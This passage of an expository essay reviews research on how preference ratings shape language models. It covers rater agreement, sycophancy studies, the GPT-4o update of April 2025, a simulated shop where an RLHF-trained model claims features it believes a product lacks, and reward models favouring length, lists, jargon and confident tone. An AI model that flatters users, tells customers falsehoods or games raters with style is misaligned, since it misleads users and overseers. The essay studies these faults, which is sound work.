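Nobody disputes that real people, some of them skilled, accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. The reading experiment shows what a model learns from a reward that cannot check anything, which is an extreme case of this view. The programming result is harder to dismiss, because the reward did check something and the cuts were milder, but nobody has rerun that experiment with new judges and without the cuts.

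### How often raters agree

People who compared 300 pairs of answers for *TaP* (2025), a method of generating preference data, agreed nearly 80% of the time with ties allowed, slightly more often than InstructGPT's raters had. That is more agreement than one might expect if raters cannot check the answers.

People do not always agree with themselves. In an experiment for *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people came back after three days and judged the same pairs of answers again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and in only 59% of those where they had first found one answer slightly better. If each person has a settled preference and is equally likely to choose the preferred answer each time, a 68% match means they choose it 80% of the time. The sample is small, so the true match rate could easily be ten points higher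 or lower.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that such wavering leans in a particular direction, so it does not average out as random wavering would. When they removed the least consistent raters from the data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They argue that many ratings record opinions people made up on the spot, and that developers should check whether the ratings reflect preferences before deciding how to combine them. However, an inconsistent rater may be facing a hard case, and removing such raters could remove people with unusual but real opinions.

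Agreement based on a shared shortcut is a more serious problem for this view, and Wen and colleagues measured it on programs. Two judges' verdicts had a correlation of 0.63 with each other and 0.59 with the two easiest tests, but only 0.49 with the full set of tests. A developer who checked only whether these judges agreed would have overestimated their accuracy.

### Experts and ordinary readers

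Having experts and other people rate the same answers shows how much knowledge changes a rating. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) made this comparison for fiction and literary non-fiction. Graduates of leading US writing programmes and three AI models each wrote short passages in the style of 50 well-known authors. Then 28 readers with similar training to the graduates and 516 college-educated general readers chose between human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

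Chakrabarty and colleagues report odds ratios, which make the differences look larger than they are. Their ratio of 1.87 corresponds to choosing the AI passage 58% of the time. The table gives the writing quality results as percentages, with the first row converted in the same way.

| AI passages | Trained readers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|
| From a model with instructions and examples | about 26% | about 57% |
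| From a model trained further on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

The two groups reached opposite verdicts on the instructed models, and preference training would widen the gap. If a model starts out writing both kinds of passage equally often and β = 5, training on the general readers' choices would make it write the AI kind about 82% of the time. With the trained readers' choices, it would almost never do so.

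The trained readers also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.41 for quality and the general readers scored 0.08. Chakrabarty and colleagues do not think the general readers were guessing, because those readers' choices still leaned clearly towards AI on average. The trained readers had all studied in similar programmes and had written the human passages themselves, although nobody judged their own, so their agreement does not prove that they were right.

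General readers who like a passage may not be making a mistake. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) reports that lay readers mostly value readability and rich vocabulary, while experts care more about how a text develops its themes and emotions. This is partly the kind of disagreement that social choice theorists worry about, and a developer who sided with the experts would be choosing one group's taste over another's. The case for siding with experts is stronger in medicine or programming, where later events can show who was right.

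### Better raters, more time and AI critics

The judges of the APPS programs were experienced in Python, and Wen and colleagues had dropped half of the original twenty for cheating or carelessness. The remaining ten still misjudged the trained model's programs 45.7% of the time. People who cannot program would probably have done worse, but the experiment did not include any. The result suggests that even skilled raters cannot reliably judge confusing code in ten minutes.

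More time should help when raters have something to check. The correct answers in QuALITY come from panels of three to five people with no time limit, so the benchmark relies on careful readers getting these questions right. But giving every rater 15 minutes instead of three would cost five times as much. Extra time also doesn't help raters who can't see the text they need to check. The reward model that left judges doing worse than chance had learned from people who also had no time limit but had not seen the whole story.

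The corrected reading experiment is the best test of giving the judge access to the evidence, since restoring the story raised accuracy from near chance to more than 70%. Chandna and colleagues restored it to the language model and the reward model at the same time, so the result does not show how much the judge's access contributed. But it suggests that ordinary chat ratings can be good enough to train an accurate model if the system applying them can see the evidence.

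An automated judge can read a long story in seconds, which is one argument for using AI to grade text or to point out its flaws to a human rater. Trials of such help have had mixed results. Among the studies Wen and colleagues cite, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that a two-turn debate did not help people answer hard reading questions, while Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. McAleese and colleagues (2024), also cited there, reported that AI critics help people catch bugs in model-written code. But Wen and colleagues add that most such methods have not been tested on subtle, misleading errors, which are the ones raters most need help with.

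An AI critic may also share the blind spots of the model it criticises. The AI graders in *TaP* agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, much more often than people did, which could mean that they were more accurate or that they made the same mistakes. Simple tools avoid this problem. In the corrected reading experiment, a program marked which quotations appeared in the story, making invented ones easy to spot.

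A developer could instead try to detect misleading answers from activity inside the model. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs, and one detection method had been almost perfect at spotting it. Wen and colleagues tried that method on their own RLHF-trained model, where it did little better than guessing.

Lang and colleagues suggest that a developer who knows what raters believe when they read each report can use those beliefs in training to correct for what the raters cannot see. In simple simulations, this produced the best behaviour in three of four cases where standard RLHF had failed. In the fourth, the ratings did not contain enough information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant would have hidden an error. Nobody knows real raters' beliefs this precisely, so more practical suggestions are to let raters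 question the model about what it did, or to combine many cheap ratings with a few from people who have seen everything.

The developer can also leave raters out where an automatic check exists, as Wen and colleagues did on both tasks. The model's programs improved, and judges became better at telling how far to trust them. On the reading task, the model answered correctly more often, but its explanations did not improve because training did not reward them. Judges had three minutes to decide, often said they were unsure, and still had little way of knowing when the model was right.

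## Whether training on ratings makes models agree with users at the cost of truth

Unlike the judges in Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, users often have an answer of their own to defend. Someone might ask an assistant whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and add that they think it does. It doesn't, and a model that agrees with the user anyway is being sycophantic.

The four views imply different outcomes in such cases. If Plato was right, raters reward agreement because it is pleasant, and more training produces more of it, especially when users rate their own conversations. Defenders of the crowd would expect most raters to choose the correction, so training should make models less sycophantic. Those who blame raters' inability to check answers would expect them to choose the correction when the error is obvious and the false answer when it is well argued. The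 objection to averaging matters least here, because the question about muscle has a factual answer, but it matters more when some people want support and others want a verdict.

### What raters and reward models chose

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) produced the first systematic evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, which tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", GPT-4 changed 32% of its answers and Claude 1.3 changed 86%. The assistants changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. When the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%. The assistants also praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to have written it.

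None of this shows that ratings were the cause. Sharma and colleagues therefore looked at 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's public preference data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or more in agreement with the user. The researchers then fitted a model of the raters' choices:

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big).$$

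Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B does and 0 if they are equal, and $\alpha_i$ is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. This formula correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices not used to fit it, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters.

Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors of a rater's choice, although in some versions of the analysis an authoritative tone predicted it better. Raters also favoured truthful answers. No single feature changed the probability that a rater would choose an answer by more than about six percentage points, but training can amplify an effect of this size. If raters split 56 to 44 in favour of agreement and the answers were otherwise alike, training at β = 5 would raise a model's rate of agreement from 50% to 77%.

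Some of that agreement was probably harmless. GPT-4 labeled which answer better matched the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs", and giving a vegetarian the meatless recipe they asked for would count as a match.

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and sorted them into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability the model Claude 2 gave that each was true. For each misconception, they compared an answer that endorsed it with a bare correction and a correction that included an explanation. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the correction with an explanation above the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time.

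The researchers deliberately favored the endorsements in this comparison. They drew 4,096 endorsements of each misconception and kept the one that another reward model scored highest, to test how well a very capable flattering model might do. The bare corrections also gave no details, so the 95% partly reflects a preference for fuller answers.

Five crowdworkers, without internet access, judged each pair of responses, one endorsing a misconception and the other correcting it with an explanation. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. The workers were not the users who had stated these beliefs, so the endorsements did not flatter them. When they chose an endorsement, it was probably because they could not tell it was wrong, as critics who doubt raters' ability to check answers would expect. Sharma and colleagues suggest pooling more people's preferences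 as one remedy. By Condorcet's jury theorem, this would help with misconceptions that most raters can recognise but make the pooled judgment worse on the rest.

### Sycophancy can fall as well as rise

Sharma and colleagues also measured the effect of increasing optimisation pressure, with mixed results. They applied best-of-N sampling, with up to 32 draws and Claude 2's reward model, to a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As the number of draws grew, the model became less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or accept a user's misattribution of a poem, such as crediting Sylvia Plath with one by John Donne.

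By contrast, mistakes like the Plath one became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, and so did feedback slanted towards what the user liked. The model was already sycophantic when this stage began, so earlier training must have contributed. The reward model was trained on AI graders' judgements of harmlessness as well as people's judgements of helpfulness, so the experiment is an imperfect test of human ratings.

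The same reward model gave better results when the researchers put a request for truthful answers in front of each conversation. It had evidently learned some ability to recognise truthful answers, and it used this ability more when the user had asked for the truth. Neither version came close to a perfect judge, which would always choose a truthful answer when there was one. For the hardest misconceptions, Sharma and colleagues drew 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. A perfect judge would still have returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, compared with about 75% for Claude 2's reward model.

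### How a lean among raters becomes a habit

Shapira and colleagues worked out mathematically when training makes a model more sycophantic. For a question in which the user states a false belief, they divide the possible answers into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. The reward tilt is the average score of the agreeing answers minus that of the correcting ones.

If there is one answer of each kind, the calculation is the same as for the cover letter. Suppose raters favour agreement 60 to 40. At β = 5, training multiplies the odds of agreement by (60/40)⁵, or about 7.6. A model that endorsed the belief in 40% of its answers before training does so in 84% afterwards, and a model that started at 1% rises to 7%.

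With many possible answers, let $p$ be the share of agreeing answers under the base policy. Let $M_1$ be the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over the agreeing answers and $M_0$ its average over the correcting ones. Training changes the share of agreeing answers by

$$\frac{p(1-p)\,(M_1-M_0)}{p\,M_1+(1-p)\,M_0}.$$

Agreement therefore increases exactly when $M_1$ is larger than $M_0$. The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the model is equally likely to agree or not, and close to zero when it almost never agrees. For this reason, Shapira and colleagues think that a model confident in its own knowledge is largely safe from this effect. But the protection is limited, because the rise from 1% to 7% is still sevenfold, and at β = 10 the same model would endorse the belief 37% of the time.

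When training is light, $M_1$ exceeds $M_0$ if the reward tilt is positive. When training is heavy, the exponential gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring answers, so a few high-scoring answers can reverse this result. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1. Most correcting answers score 0, but one in twenty explains the error so well that it scores 3. Correcting answers then average 0.15, so the tilt favours agreement. Starting from an even split, training at β = 1 raises agreement to 58%. Training at β = 2 lowers it to 26%, and at β = 5 to less than 0.1%, because the model learns to give the excellent explanation.

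A crowd that mildly prefers agreement to ordinary corrections can still train an honest model if the model sometimes produces a correction the crowd likes more than agreement. This is a good argument for defenders of ratings. Something like this could also explain why best-of-N made Claude 1.3 less sycophantic in some respects, though Sharma and colleagues did not test that explanation.

The tilt comes from the raters. If their choices fit the Bradley–Terry model, the tilt equals the log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one, averaged over all such pairs. It can favour correction even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers are tactful and beat any correction 60% of the time, while the tenth is gushing and wins only 1% of the time. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds is −0.09, which slightly favours correction.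 Heavy training (β = 5) would still raise the share of agreeing answers from 50% to 87%, because it removes the gushing answers and keeps the tactful ones. A developer who checked only for gushing answers would wrongly think the problem had gone away.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because some choose the answer that feels kinder to the user and others share the user's misconception. Raters who choose the kinder answer would support people on opposite sides of the same debate, so balancing the topics in the data wouldn't remove the bias. Because raters may share the user's misconception, the researchers also conjecture that ratings are most biased when people judge answers to their own messages, as they do when they press thumbs-up, but they have not tested this.

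### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how common a positive tilt is. From Sharma and colleagues' question sets, they took prompts in which a user tentatively suggests an answer or challenges the model's own. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. They then scored all the answers with public reward models that had been trained on people's comparisons and had between 0.4 and 7 billion parameters.

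The reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than corrective ones on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This happened slightly more often when the user issued a challenge such as "Are you sure?" than when the user suggested an answer, and larger reward models did no better than smaller ones. Corrective answers scored higher on the other 60–70% of prompts, so these models had not simply learned that users are always right.

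These percentages are rough. The two instructions probably changed the tone of the answers as well as their content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that a reward model might simply have favoured the more encouraging style. Not every prompt contained an error; one asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue. The reward models are also much smaller than those large companies can afford.

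The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different model. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts with a positive tilt and fell on the others, as the theory predicts. This was partly expected, because the researchers used the same reward model to measure the tilt and to pick the answers. But the test also showed that a tilt measured on answers one model was instructed to write carried over to answers another model gave without such instructions.

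Shapira and colleagues also compared an open model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards. This result is compatible with a positive tilt on a minority of prompts, because the overall change depends on how large the tilts are and how undecided the model was initially.

### A penalty for agreeing

Developers could try to cancel the tilt. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the score of any answer that endorses a false belief, with

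$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\ln\frac{M_1}{M_0}\right\}.$$

For the raters who split 60 to 40, λ is 0.41, which equals the advantage they gave agreement. With this penalty, the model endorses the belief 40% of the time after training, the same as before.

Shapira and colleagues prove that, among policies for which training does not increase agreement, this penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have given. The penalty does not change the relative odds of any two answers that correct the user, so the model still learns to give clear corrections, which raters prefer, rather than muddled ones.

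The guarantee is modest, since a model that was sycophantic before training stays equally sycophantic. The penalty also requires the developer to know when a user is wrong, because applying it to every question would teach the model to contradict users who were right. Finally, the developer needs a way to detect agreement, which is often implicit. Training against an imperfect detector would favour answers that it misses, such as one that never says muscle turns into fat but explains how to turn the fat back into muscle.

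A separate penalty for each question would take a lot of work, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a single penalty for all false-belief questions. It would hold the average steady, but results on individual questions would still change. A question on which raters split 80 to 20 would need a penalty of 1.39, more than three times the penalty for a 60–40 split, so any value in between would be too weak for the first question and too strong for the second.

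Papadatos and Freedman had already shown in 2024 that subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward makes best-of-N sampling less sycophantic. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their own version of this penalty, so it is unknown whether their version preserves more of the benefits of preference training than a cruder one would.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic GPT-4o update shows how a tilt towards agreeing with users can enter a product, although the explanation comes from OpenAI, the company responsible. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. On Sunday, after seeing how the model behaved, it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. The company's first post on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, put ChatGPT's users at 500 million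 a week. The updated model flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update weakened the primary reward signal, which OpenAI believes had been keeping sycophancy in check. The new signal from users' clicks can favour agreeable answers. Other changes involved memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

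A model can become more sycophantic when training shifts weight from one signal to another, even if users' taste for agreement stays the same. Suppose that on a typical false belief the primary signal scores correction 0.3 higher than agreement, while users' clicks score agreement 0.4 higher. (These numbers are invented, since OpenAI has not published the real ones.) If clicks get a fifth of the weight, correction leads by 0.16 in total reward, and at β = 5 training lowers the model's rate of agreement from 40% to 23%. If clicks get half the weight, agreement leads by 0.05, and training raises the rate from 40% to 46%.

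Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, welcomed the company's openness but thought that "including thumbs up data at all is risky". OpenAI says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. The invented numbers support OpenAI's view to the extent that clicks did no harm while another signal outweighed them. But a developer can keep them outweighed only if it measures sycophancy, and OpenAI did not test for it before release. Its expert testers had been more worried about the model's tone than about sycophancy.

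The episode fits the conjecture that people are most biased when they rate answers to their own messages, but does not confirm it, because several things changed at once and OpenAI has not reported the effect of removing only the clicks. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour problems block a launch. It also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users discover the truth later, but it would do little for a job applicant who never learns why the employer didn't reply.

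### Telling customers what they hope to hear

A model can mislead people to please them even when they have stated no belief. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied this in a simulated shop in *Machine Bullshit*, which uses "bullshit" in Frankfurt's sense of speech that disregards the truth. A customer wants a product with a certain feature but can see only the prices. The assistant may have information that the cheapest product has the feature, information that it doesn't, or no information either way. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b, a small open model, claimed the product had the feature, before and after RLHF aimed at customers' immediate satisfaction.

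| What the assistant knew | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has it | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks it | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Raters were pleased with the result and gave more than 80% of the trained model's answers the top mark.

Liang and colleagues wanted to know whether training had confused the model or made it less honest. They estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the options in a multiple-choice question, then compared these with its claims to the customer. Their Bullshit Index is 1 − |r|, where r is the correlation between belief and claim. A truthful model scores near 0, and so does one that consistently claims the opposite of what it believes, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. A model whose claims are uncorrelated with its beliefs scores 1.

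Training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that training mainly made the model stop reporting the truth, rather than lose track of it. The model resembles a doctor who panders to patients, a character missing from Plato's dialogues. This finding is more hopeful than ignorance would have been, because the model still contained the information needed for an honest answer.

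The shop is close to a worst case, because the customer cannot check anything and training rewarded satisfaction before the product arrived. Liang and colleagues also tested a much broader set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 kinds of assistant. An AI grader counted four forms of misleading language, including half-truths and unsupported claims, and each rose by only 8–10% after RLHF. The grader usually agreed with the majority of human judges, but those judges hardly agreed with one another about what counted as misleading.

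### Where giving way comes from

Some sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These included the base models, which had only learned to predict text, the finished assistants and, for two of the models, versions saved after each stage in between. Each version answered multiple-choice questions, sometimes with a suggestion from a user or a third party.

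Sycophancy is usually measured by how often a suggestion changes a model's answer. Yao and colleagues argue that this measure confuses the size of the suggestion's effect with the model's initial confidence in its answer. If a model gives the right answer 90% of the time and the suggested one 10%, the right answer leads by ln 9, or about 2.2, in log-odds. A suggestion that shifts the log-odds by 3 will overturn it. If further training makes the split 99 to 1, the lead is 4.6 and the same shift no longer changes the answer. The later stages of training made these leads two to twenty times larger and usually changed accuracy by only a few points. A low rate of changed answers may therefore reflect a large lead rather than a weak response to suggestions, and a large lead also makes a model harder to correct when it is wrong.

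Yao and colleagues found that every base model already moved towards an answer suggested in the question, and moved further when the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who is usually wrong. Base models have not been trained on ratings, so ratings cannot have taught them this. Mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's recommendation, so much of the movement was not deference.

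When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers, and almost always kept the ones they held most firmly. The finished assistants abandoned more than half of the correct answers they held least firmly and 6–52% of those they held most firmly. When the user named an alternative answer instead, the assistants switched to it on 61–100% of questions, compared with 12–52% when the same sentence came before the question.

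Results from the two model families with intermediate versions differ on the role of preference training. In OLMo-2, models gave in to users more often after each stage. In Tülu-3, the habit was strongest after the model had learned to imitate written answers, and DPO then reduced it. The Tülu-3 result counts against blaming ratings alone, but ratings may still contribute indirectly. The written answers that developers use may come from existing assistants, as OpenAI says some of its own do, and those assistants may have picked up the habit from ratings.

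Earlier studies had also disagreed. Yao and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and RLHF neither increased nor removed this tendency. They also cite a 2026 study in which models' tendency to back down when challenged grew mainly during preference training. They think these studies measured different behaviours, the first learned from ordinary text and the second from later training.

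These measurements, from October 2026, are among the newest, but they come from small models that answer with a single letter. Today's leading assistants are much larger and often reason before answering, so their rates could be very different.

Other researchers also doubt that sycophancy is a single trait. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. The answers were so similar that a program given only the text identified the kind correctly just 57.8% of the time, but the three kinds were perfectly separable in the models' internal activity. If the kinds are distinct, a penalty designed around one could miss the others.

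It is also unclear whether users would see what these tests measure as sycophancy. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) found five ways of measuring it in the literature but no research on how people perceive the answers. A user who wrongly believes that muscle turns into fat has a clear interest in being corrected, but one who shares a poem and says they wrote it may want an honest review or only encouragement. A test that counts extra praise as a fault does so whichever the user wants.

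## Whether raters reward style over substance

Praise, length, bullet points, technical vocabulary and a confident tone can all win a rater's vote without making an answer more accurate. A critic who follows Plato would expect training to fill answers with whatever impresses a crowd. A defender of the crowd can reply that people like detail and clear layout because these help them.

### How a mild liking becomes a habit

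False beliefs come up in only some conversations, but every answer has a length and a layout, so raters' preference for a style can affect everything a model writes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a dataset behind many leading open reward models. When only one answer in a pair contained a list, raters had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. If the answers were otherwise equally good and the model initially used each style half the time, training at β = 5 would put lists in 96% of its answers and jargon in 71%.

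Particular words can spread in the same way. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had two versions of a small Llama model from Meta continue nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020. One was the base model, and the other had further training, including DPO. The version with further training used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "underscore" 125 times, compared with 4.3.

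To see whether people like such words, Juzek and Ward had the trained model write many versions of the same abstracts. They made 30 pairs of similar length, each with one version containing many of the favoured words and one containing few. They left out "delve" and other notorious words, which readers may have learned to dislike. They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 52.4% of the remaining 4,039 choices went to the version with more of the favoured words.

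A preference this small would raise a model's use of the wordier style from 50% to 62% at β = 5, which cannot explain why "nuanced" became more than 80 times as common. People chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", so the word that increased most may have put them off. Juzek and Ward suggest that it stood out, as "delve" does. The experiment therefore supports a link between ratings and overused words in general, but it leaves much of the increase unexplained. Other parts of the model's training may have contributed, although Juzek and Ward think this unlikely.

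They suggest that raters may simply have liked these words, which were already becoming more common before language models, or that raters may have been skimming unfamiliar text and taken the words as a sign of quality. The second explanation fits the view that ratings go wrong when raters cannot check an answer.

### How much of the improvement is length

Length is the easiest feature of style to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained models with 7 billion parameters on three sets of preferences: people's ratings of answers to general questions (WebGPT), votes on answers at technical question sites (Stack), and artificial preferences between replies in a conversation (RLCD). Answers grew longer in all three cases, and the reward rose.

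To find out how much of the rise came from length, they sorted answers into groups of similar length and measured how far the reward rose within each group. They then ran the training again with no reward model at all. An answer of length $\ell$ simply received the score

$$1-\left|\frac{\ell}{L}-1\right|,$$

which is highest when the answer reaches a target length $L$. AI graders compared the results with the model's answers from before RLHF.

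| Preferences used | Average length before and after RLHF, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins against the starting model, ordinary RLHF | Wins against the starting model, length reward only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100, 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203, 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59, 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. On all three datasets, a reward that didn't depend on the answers' content did about as well as one learned from preferences.

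Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that the graders may have favoured long answers, but length alone does not explain the graders' choices. When the researchers drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, it won only 48% of the time on WebGPT. Those answers averaged 141 tokens, while answers from the model trained on the length reward averaged 118 and won 56% of the time. That advantage shrank when the researchers removed the penalty for diverging from the base policy. They suspect the penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to lengthen its answers by making them more descriptive. Even a crude reward for length may therefore have taught the model something useful.

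Singhal and colleagues trace the problem mainly to the reward models. When they balanced the WebGPT data so that longer answers had no advantage, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On Stack it fell from 70% to 61.9%, so that reward model had learned more about the content than the WebGPT one. Large companies can train much better reward models than these, so the 2% figure should not be taken as an estimate for current assistants.

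### Confident answers and unnoticed mistakes

Raters can see how long an answer is, but a confident tone can do more harm because it makes mistakes harder to notice. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked five models for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions made some answers cautious and others assertive. Crowdworkers, told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked a sample themselves.

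| Tone | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Ordinary | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers found the fewest errors in the assertive answers, where the researchers found the most. By the researchers' count, the workers marked errors at more than half the true rate in cautious answers but at less than a tenth of it in assertive ones. (These figures leave out answers in which the model refused the request, which cautious models did much more often.)

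The researchers checked 300 answers across five styles, or about 60 of each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two or three answers. The gap between the workers and the researchers is much too large to dismiss because of the small sample, though it may be somewhat exaggerated because the researchers knew what they were testing. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains part of their lower error rate.

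Other raters gave the answers an overall score from 1 to 5, and these scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. Hosking and colleagues could not tell whether assertiveness raised the scores or good answers seemed more assertive. Earlier in the study, they had estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

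If raters overlook errors in confident answers, preference training will reward confidence whether or not the model is right, and users will lose expressed doubt as a warning of possible errors. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence of this effect. They found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers received similar scores, but the models also differed in many other ways. Preference training does not always produce overconfidence. InstructGPT hedged too much after OpenAI told its raters to reward humility.

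### When style helps the reader

Someone repairing a bicycle may follow numbered steps more easily than a paragraph, and three correct reasons are more useful than one. Singhal and colleagues accept that length may be a legitimate goal because longer answers can be more informative. The raters Hosking and colleagues hired preferred longer answers only up to the point where the answers became repetitive. The researchers found factual errors in a smaller share of the complex answers (18.6%) than of the simple ones (25%), though these samples were also small.

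Testing whether raters prefer an answer for its style or its content requires two answers that make the same points. Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs for five features: length, lists, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to 100 questions with more of that feature. The model then rewrote the results with less of it, so that both versions were rewrites and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and four reward models scored both versions.

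The reward models scored the version with a list higher 89.5% of the time, and people liked lists nearly as much. The models' choices differed from those of the majority of human judges on only about 15% of these pairs, but on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A reward model can overvalue a style that people do not like when they see it in isolation. Perhaps jargon appeared in many answers that raters had chosen for their content, and the reward models learned to reward the jargon itself.

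The raters did like lists, but the reward models' scores wrongly implied that they liked jargon too. Hiring better raters would not necessarily correct that error, because even a rater who always chose the better answer might often choose one with technical terms.

Bharadwaj and colleagues partly corrected reward models' bias toward style by changing the training data. They made rejected answers vaguer, longer or heavier in jargon, and trained the models to score these versions below the answers people had chosen. The models' disagreement with human judges fell by 22.8 percentage points on vagueness and 17.1 on jargon, but only 3.4 on length. Scores on a general test of reward models hardly changed. On lists, where the models had already matched people's taste well, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%.

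The experiment measured which version people preferred but did not test whether lists helped them understand or remember more, so it does not show whether raters are right to prefer lists. A list can make an answer easier to scan while hiding the connections between its points, and a rater who reads it once may notice only that it is easier to scan.

Preference data can also reduce how much a reward model favors style. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, compared an open reward model before and after its developers added Anthropic's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness to its training. The extra score for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81, while the effect of harmlessness rose from −0.85 to 2.09. The ratings had evidently led the model to give harmlessness more weight than eloquence. The model was still easy to mislead, however, because rewriting the texts in a more positive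 tone made its scores disagree with people's choices more often.

### Whether AI graders do better

Replacing human raters with AI graders does not remove these biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues gave their response pairs to three leading models of early 2025, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models' preferences differed most from people's on length and vagueness. The models also preferred the version that agreed excessively with the user about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

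In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) report that winning an AI grader's approval did not correlate with progress on more concrete measures of a model's behaviour. This is a reason for caution about the length experiment on WebGPT, Stack and RLCD, whose win rates came entirely from AI graders. Newer graders may favour style less, but a developer would have to compare their ratings with people's on pairs like these to find out.

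### Chatbot Arena

The largest public test of crowd appeal is Chatbot Arena, a website that began as an academic project in 2023 and was later renamed LMArena, then Arena. A visitor types any request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for one or declares a tie, usually before relying on either answer. As Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the operators use the Bradley–Terry model to turn the votes into a ranking, giving each model a single score. Unlike a simple count of wins, this score accounts for the strength of a model's opponents. On the usual scale, a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time.

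In 2024, the small and cheap GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high on the site and Anthropic's Claude surprisingly low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), a post by the group then running the site, attributed this partly to style. The group added length and Markdown (the marks that produce headings, bold type and lists) to the calculation. In such a model, the chance that A beats B becomes

$$P(A \succ B)=\sigma\Big(s_A-s_B+\sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big),$$

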